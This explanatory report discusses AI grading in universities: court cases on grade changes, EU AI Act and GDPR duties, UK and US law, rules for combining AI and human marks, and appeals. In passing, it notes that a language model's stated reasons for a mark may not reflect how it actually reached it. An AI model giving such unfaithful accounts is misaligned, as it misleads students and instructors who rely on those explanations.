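American courts have disagreed about whether the Constitution protects an instructor's grade. In the Sixth Circuit case *Parate v. Isibor* (1989), Natthu Parate, an engineering professor at Tennessee State University, had given a B to a student who scored 86.4 and whom he had seen cheating on the final exam. The dean told him to change the grade to an A and sign a memorandum lowering the grade boundary for the whole course. Parate eventually signed because he feared reprisals, and the university later declined to renew his contract.

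The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that a professor who assigns a letter grade is sending the student a message, so the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevents officials at a public university from compelling the professor to change it. But the same court held in *Yohn v. University of Michigan Regents* that professors have no constitutional right to insist that a grade stand, so the university can change the grade itself.

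The Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Brown v. Armenti* (2001). According to a summary by the University of Alabama in Huntsville, a professor failed a student who had attended only three of 15 classes, then refused his university president's order to change the F to an "incomplete". Jacobs, in *Grade "A" Certified*, reports that the professor, Robert Brown, had taught at the university for 28 years. Brown said the university suspended him for refusing, then fired him for criticising the president. The court treated grading as part of the university's freedom to decide how to teach a course. It found no First Amendment right to expression through the university's grading procedure, according to *Professors must follow school grading policies* (Elbayoumy, 2001).

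Neither case involved a machine, but the disagreement would matter if a public university tried to impose AI marks. Under the reasoning in *Parate*, officials couldn't force a professor to submit an AI mark as the professor's own, though they might be able to enter it themselves. Under *Brown*, they could probably order the professor to submit it. The AAUP distinguishes professional academic freedom from First Amendment rights, and a contract or faculty handbook may give instructors more protection than the Constitution does.

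Michigan State University's *Academic Rights and Responsibilities* entitles students to evaluations that represent the instructor's "good faith judgments" of their performance. An instructor who confirms an AI mark without reading the work has arguably made no such judgement.

The university should be able to forbid or suspend an AI grader, and instructors should be able to refuse one. Utah already makes AI grading optional for instructors. If the university or an instructor wants to change an individual mark after its release, someone who knows the subject should read the work first.

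### The case for giving the AI grader more authority

Human marking is slow. Copeland imagines a lecturer with 50 essays of 1,500 words who writes 200 words of feedback on each. If the lecturer read each essay once, they would read and write 85,000 words in total for one assignment in one course, nearly the length of George Orwell's *1984*.

Human marking is also inconsistent, as the low correlations between some pairs of markers show. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that double marking and moderation exist because human judgement has never been fully reliable. The association, which promotes technology in assessment, therefore thinks AI should be judged on whether it can improve marking, not on whether it is perfect. It cites a project in which AI marks agreed with a moderated benchmark more than 91% of the time and low-confidence answers went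 to people. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many marks each answer carried and how many answers people marked.

The best evidence for this side is probably that language models agree closely with examiners on GCSE English essays. If an AI grader is more accurate than human markers, letting them override it could make the marks worse.

But greater accuracy doesn't by itself justify leaving people out. Suppose the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 4 marks and a marker's have one of 6. If the errors are independent and average zero, the mean of the two marks has an error of:

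√(4² + 6²) ÷ 2 = 3.6 marks

This is better than the AI alone, even though the human marker is much less accurate. The benefit shrinks if the two tend to make the same mistakes, and someone still has to pay the marker.

Supporters also say that critics apply a double standard. Williamson cites Zerilli and colleagues (2019), who argue that people can't fully explain their own decisions either, so demanding complete transparency from AI is unrealistic. She also cites Maclure's reply (2021) that institutions have procedures to limit individual error and bias in human judgement. That reply is stronger for national examinations, which have standardised training and monitoring, than for a university essay with one reader. Universities could also subject an AI grader's marks to moderation and appeals, so Maclure's argument supports strict procedures more than a permanent ban.

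### Accountability, expertise, trust and shared errors

A lecturer can explain a mark to a colleague, admit a mistake and face consequences for carelessness. An AI grader can produce an explanation, but Williamson cites research showing that a language model's stated reasons may not reflect how it arrived at a mark. This makes it harder to meet Utah's requirement that instructors be able to explain the final grade, because an instructor who only passes on the AI's reasons may be giving the student a plausible but false account of how the mark was reached. Giving the AI more authority would also leave the instructor responsible for decisions they had little part in making.

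People also learn to judge work by marking it. Dave Clements, a physicist at Imperial, predicted in comments to Daka that a professor who keeps outsourcing feedback to a language model will get worse at giving it. New teaching assistants who did the same would have less chance to learn the skill in the first place. Williamson raises a related concern that a system trained to reproduce past marking captures the expert judgement of one period, whereas markers revise their idea of good work as their subject changes.

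Trust is harder to assess, because much of the evidence is about feedback rather than marks. Gordon and Walker cite a survey of more than 6,000 students, who valued AI feedback for being immediate and objective but rated human feedback as more trustworthy. They also cite a 2024 study in which students who mistook AI feedback for human feedback tended to rate it higher. Some of the distrust may therefore come from knowing that AI wrote the feedback. That distrust still matters, because a university can't honestly hide its use of AI. Flores and colleagues add that some students find it hypocritical for staff to grade with AI while restricting students' own use of it.

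The most serious objection is that an AI grader can repeat one error across a whole cohort, or across a whole degree. Suppose a degree result is the average of eight equal modules, each with a different human marker, and each marker's error has a standard deviation of 6 marks. If the errors are independent, the error in the average is:

6 ÷ √8 = 2.1 marks

When several people mark a student's modules, harsh and generous marks partly cancel out. But if one AI grader marks all eight modules and gives a student 6 marks too few each time because of how they write, the degree result is also 6 marks too low. An error that affects only certain students is much harder to find than one that affects everyone equally, which is easy to correct once someone notices it. Using the same AI grader in every module also removes the differences between markers that might have revealed the error.

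For essays that count towards a degree, these objections outweigh the savings, because AI graders have so far agreed poorly with university markers. The case for giving AI the final say is much stronger for work like Chatley's coding exercises, where a detailed rubric defines most of what the model checks and each mark is a small part of the module. A university could let AI marks stand for such work after a local trial, as long as a person reviews the work when a student asks.

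## What do data protection and AI laws require of a university that uses an AI grader?

The legal requirements for AI marking differ sharply from one country to another. The EU's AI Act will impose detailed duties on universities that use AI graders, mostly from 2 December 2027. Data protection law in the EU and the UK already gives students rights over their scripts and over important decisions made without real human involvement. US federal law protects the privacy of student records but doesn't require a human to mark students' work.

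### Why marking is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, allows "high-risk" uses under strict conditions, and leaves most others largely unregulated. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

The European Commission explains in *Education and vocational training* that such systems may determine the course of a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living. Badly designed systems may also discriminate. One of its examples of a high-risk system analyses tests, quizzes or exams that count towards a final evaluation and proposes grades.

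An AI grader can therefore be high-risk even if a lecturer decides every mark. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement is one of the duties that follow from the classification and has no effect on the classification itself. The Commission's example doesn't set a minimum weight for the assessment, so weekly coding exercises like those at Imperial would probably count if a university in the EU used them.

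The guidelines could still change. The Commission consulted on them from 19 May to 23 July 2026, according to Arendt's *AI Act*. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, expects the final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge.

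### Exceptions for narrow and preparatory tasks

Article 6 of the EU AI Act exempts a system on the Act's high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the article's wording. The system must also fit one of four descriptions, which the Commission illustrates with examples from education.

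| Exception | Example |
|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Calculating a weighted average of marks already awarded |
| Improving completed human work | Finding ambiguous wording in an exam that a teacher has written |
| Detecting patterns in earlier decisions | Flagging an instructor's departure from their usual marking |
| Preparatory task | Indexing or translating admissions documents |

None of these systems reads a script and suggests a mark. The exceptions also don't apply to profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work. The third example is therefore less certain, because software that tracks one instructor's marking over time may be profiling the instructor.

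The University of Cambridge's idea of using AI as a "second pair of eyes" is also hard to classify. An AI that re-marks every script checks human decisions, but it also evaluates students' work, and its mark may lead a person to change the original.

A supplier that relies on an exception must document why it applies and register the system, so a university can ask to see this assessment before buying. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amends the Act, simplifies registration but keeps both duties.

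### A university's duties as deployer

A university that buys an AI grader is normally its "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system. The company that develops and supplies the grader is the "provider". The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The university must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
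- ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the grader, and suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- tell students that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to assist with those decisions
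- if it is a public authority, comply with the registration rules and not use an unregistered system

These duties support some practices that help catch bad marks. For example, a teaching assistant who needs permission to change an AI mark arguably lacks the authority that Article 26 requires. Six months of logs may not be enough for a late appeal, so the university should keep the relevant records until the student can no longer challenge the mark.

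The EU AI Act requires providers to declare their system's accuracy but doesn't set a minimum level of agreement with human markers, so a university could comply with the Act and still use an AI grader that would fail a local trial. Students have a right to be told that an AI grader is being used, but Article 26 doesn't give them a right to opt out.

Public universities, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the grader. Article 27 requires them to describe how they will use it and how often, who it will affect, what harms are likely, how humans will oversee it and what the university will do if something goes wrong. Trial results for each student group would be useful evidence for this assessment.

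The European Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, universities will have to send the results to the national authority that enforces the AI Act and update the information when it changes. They can refer to their data protection assessment instead of repeating it.

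Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The university must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, which would be difficult if a lecturer had confirmed the mark without reading the essay. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* adds that people can complain to the national authority, and that most breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Each country decides whether and how much to fine public bodies, so public universities may face smaller penalties or none.

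### When the university becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer can take on the provider's much heavier duties. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), this happens when an organisation puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use.

A university is most likely to become a provider by repurposing an existing system. For example, it might buy a general chatbot to help staff draft emails, then give lecturers a standard prompt for marking essays with it. The chatbot was not high-risk when the university bought it, but the new purpose makes it high-risk, and the university probably becomes its provider. A university that builds its own AI grader, as NYU Stern did with Viva, would also normally be the provider if it used the system in the EU.

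According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a provider's duties include assessing whether the system conforms to the Act, signing a declaration, attaching the CE mark used on regulated products, and registering the system. Providers also need technical documentation and systems for managing risk and quality. A university can assess an AI grader's conformity without hiring an outside body, but the work would still be too much for most departments.

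The 2026 amendment requires the original supplier to help the new provider with documentation, known failures and technical access, unless the supplier has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A university should therefore check the chatbot's terms for such a restriction before writing the marking prompt.

The law is less clear when one lecturer pastes essays into a chatbot against university policy. The university could argue that it never changed the chatbot's purpose, especially if it enforces its policy. That argument is weaker if managers know about the practice and allow it. If a supplier's update adds proposed marks to a feedback tool, the university needs a legal check as well as any renewed academic approval.

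### Dates, and what applies already

The rules for systems in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Most of the standards are still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

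Some rules already apply:

- Since February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition in educational institutions, as the European Commission's *AI Act* notes. The ban covers software that infers emotions from biometric data such as a voice, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. An oral exam system could mark a transcript, but it could not award marks for sounding confident if it inferred that from the student's voice.
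- Universities must take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use AI systems. The amended rule doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.
- Since August 2026, suppliers have had to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This would cover an AI oral examiner. It doesn't clearly require a lecturer to disclose that AI drafted the written feedback.

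The right to an explanation in Article 86 may also apply already, because the article is in none of the three sections of the Act that the amendment's introduction postpones. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A court or regulator will have to settle whether the right applies yet.

AI graders already in use by December 2027 may be exempt from the new high-risk duties for a time, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. The exemption may be short for graders that use language models, though it is unclear whether a new model version alone counts as a significant change. The 2024 text required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030 even if their design hadn't changed.

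### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018, and its rules on automated decisions apply whether or not the software uses AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A mark that decides whether a student gets a degree very probably has such an effect. A practice quiz mark doesn't, but marks that count for a small part of a module are harder to classify.

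A university can automate a significant decision if doing so is necessary for its contract with the student, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the student explicitly consents. The university will find necessity hard to show when lecturers could mark the work. Consent is valid only if students can refuse without being disadvantaged, so the university would need to offer human marking on equal terms. When the university relies on a contract or consent, students can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

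A person's involvement has to be real for the decision to fall outside Article 22. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require that person to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. A lecturer who clicks "Confirm" without opening the script doesn't meet that standard.

The Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score for a loan applicant, and a lender then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

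An AI grader's proposed mark could be a decision for the same reason if lecturers nearly always accept it, but it is unclear whether a court would extend the ruling to marking. The court was worried that applicants would have no protection if the agency disclaimed the decision and the lender couldn't explain the score. A university, by contrast, usually controls both the AI grader and the final mark, so the student knows whom to ask.

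In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula isn't enough, and a language model's explanation of its own marking may not be either, because it can be plausible but false.

The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so a university planning automated marking should check the current text.

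### Exam scripts and comments as personal data

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data because they reflect the candidate's knowledge and thinking. An examiner's comments are also personal data because they express an opinion about the candidate's performance. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had asked for his script under data protection law after failing the same exam four times, and the Irish accountancy institute had refused, arguing that the script was not personal data.

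An AI grader's comments and proposed mark are probably personal data for the same reason. A student could then ask for the AI's mark as well as the final one, even if the lecturer rejected it or the university collected it only for a trial. The ruling doesn't cover the exam questions, and it probably doesn't cover a general rubric or prompt either.

Access doesn't entitle the student to a better mark. The court said candidates can't use the right to correct inaccurate data to change wrong answers after the exam, but they could use it if someone had mixed up two scripts or lost some of the pages. An AI grader marking the wrong student's file would be a similar error. Whether it undervalued a good argument would be a question of academic judgement.

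Scripts are personal data, so when a lecturer uploads them to an AI service, the university needs a lawful basis for doing so and a contract that controls what the supplier does with them. Removing names helps protect students, but a script remains personal data in the university's hands if the university can still link it to a student.

British students have a narrower right of access. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 lets a university refuse to release what candidates write in an exam. This exemption doesn't cover the examiner's comments or the marks, though the university can delay releasing them if a student asks before the results are out.

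### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed the rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it.

The Act doesn't specify how long a lecturer must spend on a script or how much of it they must read. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations that add detail. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but aren't bound by it, because the ruling came after the UK left the EU.

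The new UK rule is more permissive than the EU's. A university can automate most significant decisions without showing that the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the student's explicit consent. It must still tell students about the decision, let them make representations, have a person intervene if they ask and let them contest the result.

Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. A nursing student's reflective essay about their own illness could fall under these limits. A university that wants to automate essay marking therefore has to consider both how well the AI grader marks and what students are likely to write about.

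These rules can also apply to automated decisions made by ordinary software, without a language model. Before the change, the UK's Information Commissioner gave the example of an exam board that marks multiple-choice papers by machine and posts the results.

### What FERPA protects in the United States

The US Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 applies to universities that receive federal education funding. It lets students inspect their education records, normally within 45 days of asking, and restricts disclosure of those records without consent. A university can share them with an AI supplier that performs a service for it if the university directly controls how the supplier uses and keeps them. A lecturer's personal chatbot account is unlikely to meet that condition.

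Students can also ask the university to amend a record that is inaccurate or misleading, and can have a hearing if it refuses. But this process is for errors in the record. In *Tarka v. Cunningham* (1990), the Fifth Circuit appeals court held that a student couldn't use FERPA to contest the merits of a grade. For example, a student can use FERPA to get the record corrected if the instructor awarded an A and the software uploaded a B, but has to use the university's own procedure to contest a B that the AI grader gave the essay and the instructor agreed with.

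The Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that students cannot sue a university for breaking FERPA. They can instead complain to the Department of Education. FERPA does not require a university to announce that it uses an AI grader or to explain the grader's marks, though state law may add other duties.

### How the laws apply to three uses

The table compares three ways of using AI on an essay that counts for half of a final-year module.

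| Law | AI drafts feedback after a lecturer has fixed the mark | AI proposes a mark that a lecturer confirms | AI posts the mark directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably not high-risk; awaits final guidelines | High-risk under the draft guidelines | High-risk |
| GDPR Article 22 | Doesn't apply to the mark | Doesn't apply if the lecturer really judges the work; unsettled if the lecturer relies heavily on the AI | Probably applies, so the university needs one of the exceptions |
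| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Don't apply to the mark | Apply if human involvement isn't meaningful; no fixed test yet | Probably apply; legal with safeguards, but stricter for sensitive data |
| FERPA | Privacy and access rules apply | The same | The same |

AI-drafted feedback can't influence a mark the lecturer has already decided. But if the lecturer reads the AI's assessment before choosing a mark, the tool looks more like one of the European Commission's high-risk examples, a learning assistant whose reports help teachers decide grades.

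Cases where a lecturer confirms the AI's mark are the hardest to judge. Suppose the lecturer spends three minutes on each of 240 essays and accepts 237 of the AI's marks. The university could say that the lecturer was qualified and free to change any of them. A student could reply that three minutes was too short to read the essay, so the AI had in effect decided the mark. A provisional mark that the lecturer recorded before seeing the AI's would be good evidence of human judgement, but the acceptance rate wouldn't settle the argument.

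A university may be able to post the AI grader's mark directly. The AI Act requires human oversight of the grader, but Article 26 doesn't require a person to confirm every mark. In the EU, the GDPR is the bigger obstacle for this essay, because the university would need an exception to the restriction on fully automated decisions. A British university could post the mark if it provided the required safeguards, but it would need enough qualified staff to re-mark the work of every student who asked for a human decision.

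## How should a disputed mark be settled?

A mark can be disputed before or after its release. Before release, the AI grader and a human marker may give a script different marks, and the university has to settle on one. After release, a student may contest the result, and the university has to decide who rereads the script and what that person may change. These disputes need separate rules because the student has no part in the first and may have legal rights in the second.

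### Turning two marks into one

Suppose an AI grader gives an essay 56 and a human marker, who hasn't seen that mark, gives it 63. An upper second starts at 60, so the student's class depends on how the department combines the marks. A third reader, who has seen neither mark, gives the essay 60.

| Rule | Calculation | Final mark | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the AI's mark and the marker's | (56 + 63) ÷ 2 | 59.5 | Lower second |
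| Average all three marks | (56 + 63 + 60) ÷ 3 | 59.7 | Lower second |
| Use the third reader's mark | None | 60 | Upper second |
| Average the two closest marks | (60 + 63) ÷ 2 | 61.5 | Upper second |
| Average the two human marks | (63 + 60) ÷ 2 | 61.5 | Upper second |
| Keep the marker's mark | None | 63 | Upper second |

These classes assume that the department doesn't round up. If it rounds to the nearest whole mark, 59.5 and 59.7 both become 60, and the student gets an upper second under every rule. The written rule should therefore include the rounding method, and the department has to settle the whole rule before anyone sees the marks. Otherwise, whoever resolves the dispute could choose a calculation that gives the class they want.

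Averaging the two closest marks is an unstable way to discard an outlier. If the third reader had given 59 instead of 60, the closest marks would have been 56 and 59, and the result would have been 57.5, four marks lower.

British marking policies often put discussion before averaging when two markers disagree. South Essex College's *UE Marking Policy*, which sets out University of Essex rules, requires the markers to make every effort to agree a mark "rather than merely averaging the two marks". If they can't agree, a third person can arbitrate. Durham University's *Double Marking and Moderating* gives an example of a rule that allows averaging only when the marks differ by less than 5% for the module as a whole and fall in the same class. Under that rule, the markers would have to discuss the essay above if it were the module's only assessment.

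An AI grader can't properly take part in that discussion, because the reasons it gives may not reflect how it arrived at the mark. A third reader who sees neither mark is a better option, but this takes a lot of staff time. If the differences between AI and human marks average zero and have a standard deviation of 7, about 48% of essays will have a gap of more than five marks. In a module with 240 essays, that means 114 extra readings, or 38 hours at 20 minutes each.

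With a limit of ten marks, third readings would take only about 12 hours, but the essay in the example would not get one. A department could use the ten-mark limit in general and the five-mark limit when the marks fall in different classes.

### AI as a colleague or as a warning signal

A department that averages the AI's mark with the marker's gives them equal weight, so half of any error in the AI's mark reaches the student. This falls to a third if the department also includes a second human mark in the average. If the department uses only human marks, the AI's mark influences which essays are read again but doesn't count towards the grade. If it averages the two closest of the three marks, the AI's mark has half the weight when it is one of those two and none when it isn't. If the department keeps the original marker's mark, flagging the disagreement is useless unless the marker at least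 reads the essay again.

ETS, which runs the GRE, has studied both approaches for the test's writing section. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes a "check score" model, in which the final score always comes from people. The human score stands if the machine's score is close enough to it. If not, a second person reads the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. If those differ by more than a point, ETS gets another human score.

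*Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman, 2017) argues for replacing that model with one that combines human and machine scores. The study compared six ways of calculating the score on six samples of essays.

The argument for treating the AI as a colleague is that averaging more marks reduces random error. Suppose the AI grader, the marker and the third reader each make independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 6 marks. The typical errors are then:

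- average of all three marks: 6 ÷ √3 = 3.5 marks
- average of the two human marks: 6 ÷ √2 = 4.2 marks
- third reader's mark alone: 6 marks

But an AI grader may, on average, mark some kinds of script too high or too low. In the study of three British universities, the language models gave Firsts about 12 marks too few on average. Averaging all three marks would therefore take about four marks off a typical First, and averaging the AI's mark with one marker's would take off about six.

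Under the check-score model, a biased AI grader mainly makes more work for staff. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, researchers deliberately biased the engine to imitate the effect of training it on weaker test takers. The need for adjudication rose by 5% to 8%, but the final writing scores agreed more closely with all-human scoring than before, probably because more essays had a second human reader. The engine was much older than today's language models, so the figures may not apply to them. The check-score model also can't catch a mistake that the AI and the marker both make, because their marks won't differ enough to trigger another reading.

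Averaging the human marks is the safer rule for essays that count towards a degree. An AI grader's mark could reasonably count for short, structured answers if a trial at the university has found little bias at any level of student performance.

A university may have to change its regulations to allow a second human reading of flagged essays alone. Durham University requires double marking to cover every script, since otherwise some students would be treated differently. The University of Bristol's *Marking, moderation and anonymity* says that moderation should not change individual marks in isolation. Rereading only the flagged essays is neither double marking nor moderation under these rules, so the regulations should describe it as a separate procedure. It is still fair if the same limit for flagging applies to every essay.

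### What a dispute policy should contain

Students need to know how they can contest a mark. A government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Education* refers to good practice guidance from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales. Under this guidance, universities should state clearly what their appeals process covers and on what grounds students can appeal. A university that uses an AI grader needs further clauses, and the table gives some suggestions.

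| Clause | Suggested content |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Before submission, tell students what the AI grader will do. With the result, tell them whether it proposed the mark and whether a person read the whole script. |
| Grounds | Accept appeals about a breach of procedure, a factual error such as a missing page, evidence of bias, or the lack of a human reading. |
| Deadlines | Give students, for example, ten working days to ask for a review and the university 15 to answer. |
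| Records | Keep the script as the AI received it, the AI's original output, the model version, prompt and rubric, and every human mark with the time it was entered. |
| Reviewer | Choose an academic in the subject who had no part in the marking and who records a mark before seeing any earlier one. |
| Changes to the mark | Tell students before they apply whether the mark can go down. |
| Reasons | Have the reviewer explain the decision in writing, with reference to the script and the rubric. |
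| Other students | If the review finds a fault that may have affected other scripts, check all of them. |

Disclosure matters partly because students need evidence to appeal. Oxford Brookes University's *Academic Appeals Procedure*, for example, excludes appeals without supporting evidence unless the student has a valid reason for not providing it. A student can hardly prove that an AI grader chose a mark if only the university has the records.

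Those records have to include the AI's original output. Williamson notes that a language model may give different outputs for the same answer, so running the script again may not show what the marker saw. The University of Bristol already expects the record of moderation to serve as evidence in an appeal, and Durham University wants external examiners to have the original and agreed marks.

Hiding the earlier marks may not keep the reviewer's judgement independent, because an appeal suggests that the student thinks the mark is too low. The department can mix the disputed essay with three others from the same module and ask the reviewer to mark all four. This adds about an hour of work.

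The hardest clause to write is the one about whether a mark can go down. Suppose the original mark and the new one have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 6. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of 8.5. If students always keep the higher mark, their average gain is:

average gain = 0.4 × 8.5 = 3.4 marks

If a review can only raise a mark, students who ask for one gain on average, even if the original marks were right on average. If marks can also go down, the average gain is zero, but cautious students are less likely to ask for a review.

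It seems fair to let a review lower a mark only if a marker has already judged the work properly and students know in advance that the mark could go down. If only the AI has graded the work, the review is the first time a person judges it, and the university should promise that the mark won't go down.

A review may also uncover a problem that affects other students, such as a faulty question or a page the software couldn't read. Durham University requires moderators who find a wrong mark to identify the reason for the error, find every other script it might apply to and agree a change for all of them. The same approach would work after an appeal.

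### Appeals at Utah and LSE

The University of Utah requires a full human review on request whenever AI has assisted with grading. Its *AI-Assisted Grading Syllabus Statement*, a template for instructors, explains how to get one. The student submits a written request and briefly identifies the concerns. The instructor then carries out an "independent review" and replies. Both the request and the reply have deadlines, but the template leaves the number of days blank.

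Students can also ask in advance to be graded without AI, particularly for reflective or personal writing. They don't have to give a reason, but the instructor has to accommodate reasonable requests only "whenever feasible".

The review is weak because the instructor who carries it out has normally already seen the AI's output and approved the mark. The template also states that a request "will not negatively affect the student". The university should clarify whether this means that the mark can't go down or only that nobody will hold the request against the student.

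LSE's policy seems much stricter. Gordon and Walker state that students can't challenge academic judgement where staff have "appropriately used" AI-assisted feedback, in line with standard university regulations. A student could still argue that the use was inappropriate, for instance because the lecturer used an unapproved tool, let the AI do the first reading or didn't tell students about the tool.

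LSE and Utah treat challenges differently partly because they allow AI to do different things. LSE normally expects an educator to do the first reading and doesn't let AI make marking decisions, so a human judgement should already exist when a student complains. Utah allows an AI grader to suggest a preliminary score, which gives students more reason to want a person to mark the work afresh. A university that combined Utah's permission with LSE's restriction on challenges would give students the least protection. An AI grader could propose the mark, and a student who suspected that the lecturer had barely checked it would have no right to another reading.

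### Academic judgement in England

LSE's restriction reflects a long-standing principle in English higher education. Section 12 of the Higher Education Act 2004 bars the OIA from reviewing any part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement.

The OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)* limits academic judgement to matters "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential", so a decision doesn't qualify just because an academic made it. Marks, degree classes and the quality of feedback normally qualify, but the fairness of a procedure, the facts of a case, the handling of evidence and the presence of bias do not. The OIA can also consider whether an academic has given an opinion outside their area of competence.

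The courts make a similar distinction. The Court of Appeal case *Clark v University of Lincolnshire and Humberside* (2000) began when Joanne Clark lost her final-year paper to a computer failure the day before the deadline. She had no backup and could hand in only notes copied from a published commentary. The examiners failed her for plagiarism. After an appeal, they marked the paper again and gave it 0. A committee of governors decided that 0 was not an appropriate academic response, but the university's Academic Board let the mark stand. Clark resat her finals, got a third-class degree and sued for breach of contract.

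Lord Justice Sedley held that it would be "jejune and inappropriate" for courts to decide what mark or class a student deserved, but that they could hear some contract claims by students against universities. Clark could argue that the Academic Board had failed to follow the governors' decision, and that the university had treated a Third as the highest class available to her when its rules said only that students who resat would not "normally" get more. The two sides settled before the court gave its judgment, so it never decided whether these claims were right.

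The same distinction would apply to an AI-proposed mark. The court wouldn't decide whether an essay deserved 58 or 62, but it could probably consider whether the university had broken a contractual promise that a lecturer would read it. *Is academic judgement now open to legal challenge?* (Lawson and Glenister, 2015) goes further and argues that academic immunity is "not the trump card it was".

The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes one complaint that comes close to this issue. An MBA student complained that the feedback on a dissertation was too generic to be useful, and that a detection tool had identified part of the feedback as AI-generated. The university denied using AI and said that markers followed a standard template. The OIA rejected the complaint. It found that the university could reasonably give more weight to the marker's account of how they marked the work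 than to an unreliable detection tool. The dissertation had also been double-marked, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment. Whether the feedback was good enough was a matter of academic judgement.

### Could AI marking weaken this protection?

In Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), Jim Dickinson argues that using AI to mark could cost universities the protection given to academic judgement. He says this protection depends on an expert having looked at the work and judged it. The OIA can't question that judgement, but it can ask whether anyone made one, because who or what decided a mark is a question of fact. If a lecturer only signed off the AI's mark, there may be no academic judgement to protect. Dickinson adds that an AI first pass saves time only if the lecturer doesn't really redo the thinking, and that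 the mark then stops being the lecturer's judgement.

Some official wording supports him. He reports that the OIA's draft new rules describe academic judgement as a decision that only someone with the appropriate expertise can make. The University of Cambridge's *Academic Judgment* refers to the "professional and scholarly knowledge and expertise" of university staff and external examiners, a description that does not cover an AI grader.

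However, the OIA's current definition can also be read as covering any question for an expert, even one that a machine has answered. What an essay deserves is such a question, so under this reading the OIA still couldn't raise a mark from 58 to 62. It could look at how the university produced the mark and, if nobody had read the essay, recommend that someone do so.

A student with a strong case would therefore probably win a proper re-mark, but the new mark might not be higher. This is a smaller loss for universities than Dickinson's title suggests, though it could still be expensive, because a successful complaint about the procedure would apply to everyone whose work was marked under it.

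The natural reply to Dickinson is that a lecturer who actually judged the work keeps the protection, whatever software they used. Academics already use rubrics and consult colleagues, and their decisions still count as academic judgement. The MBA case gives this reply some indirect support, because the OIA relied on the marker's account of how they had marked the dissertation, although that marker had reportedly used no AI. A lecturer who had used an AI grader would need to show what they did themselves.

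As with data protection law, a provisional mark that the lecturer saved before seeing the AI's mark would be good evidence for the university, while a log of a three-minute check would help the student. A lecturer who sees the AI's mark and then reads the whole essay falls between these cases. Anchoring may have influenced the result, but the lecturer has still formed a view. The OIA's definition doesn't require that view to be free from outside influence, so it would probably count.

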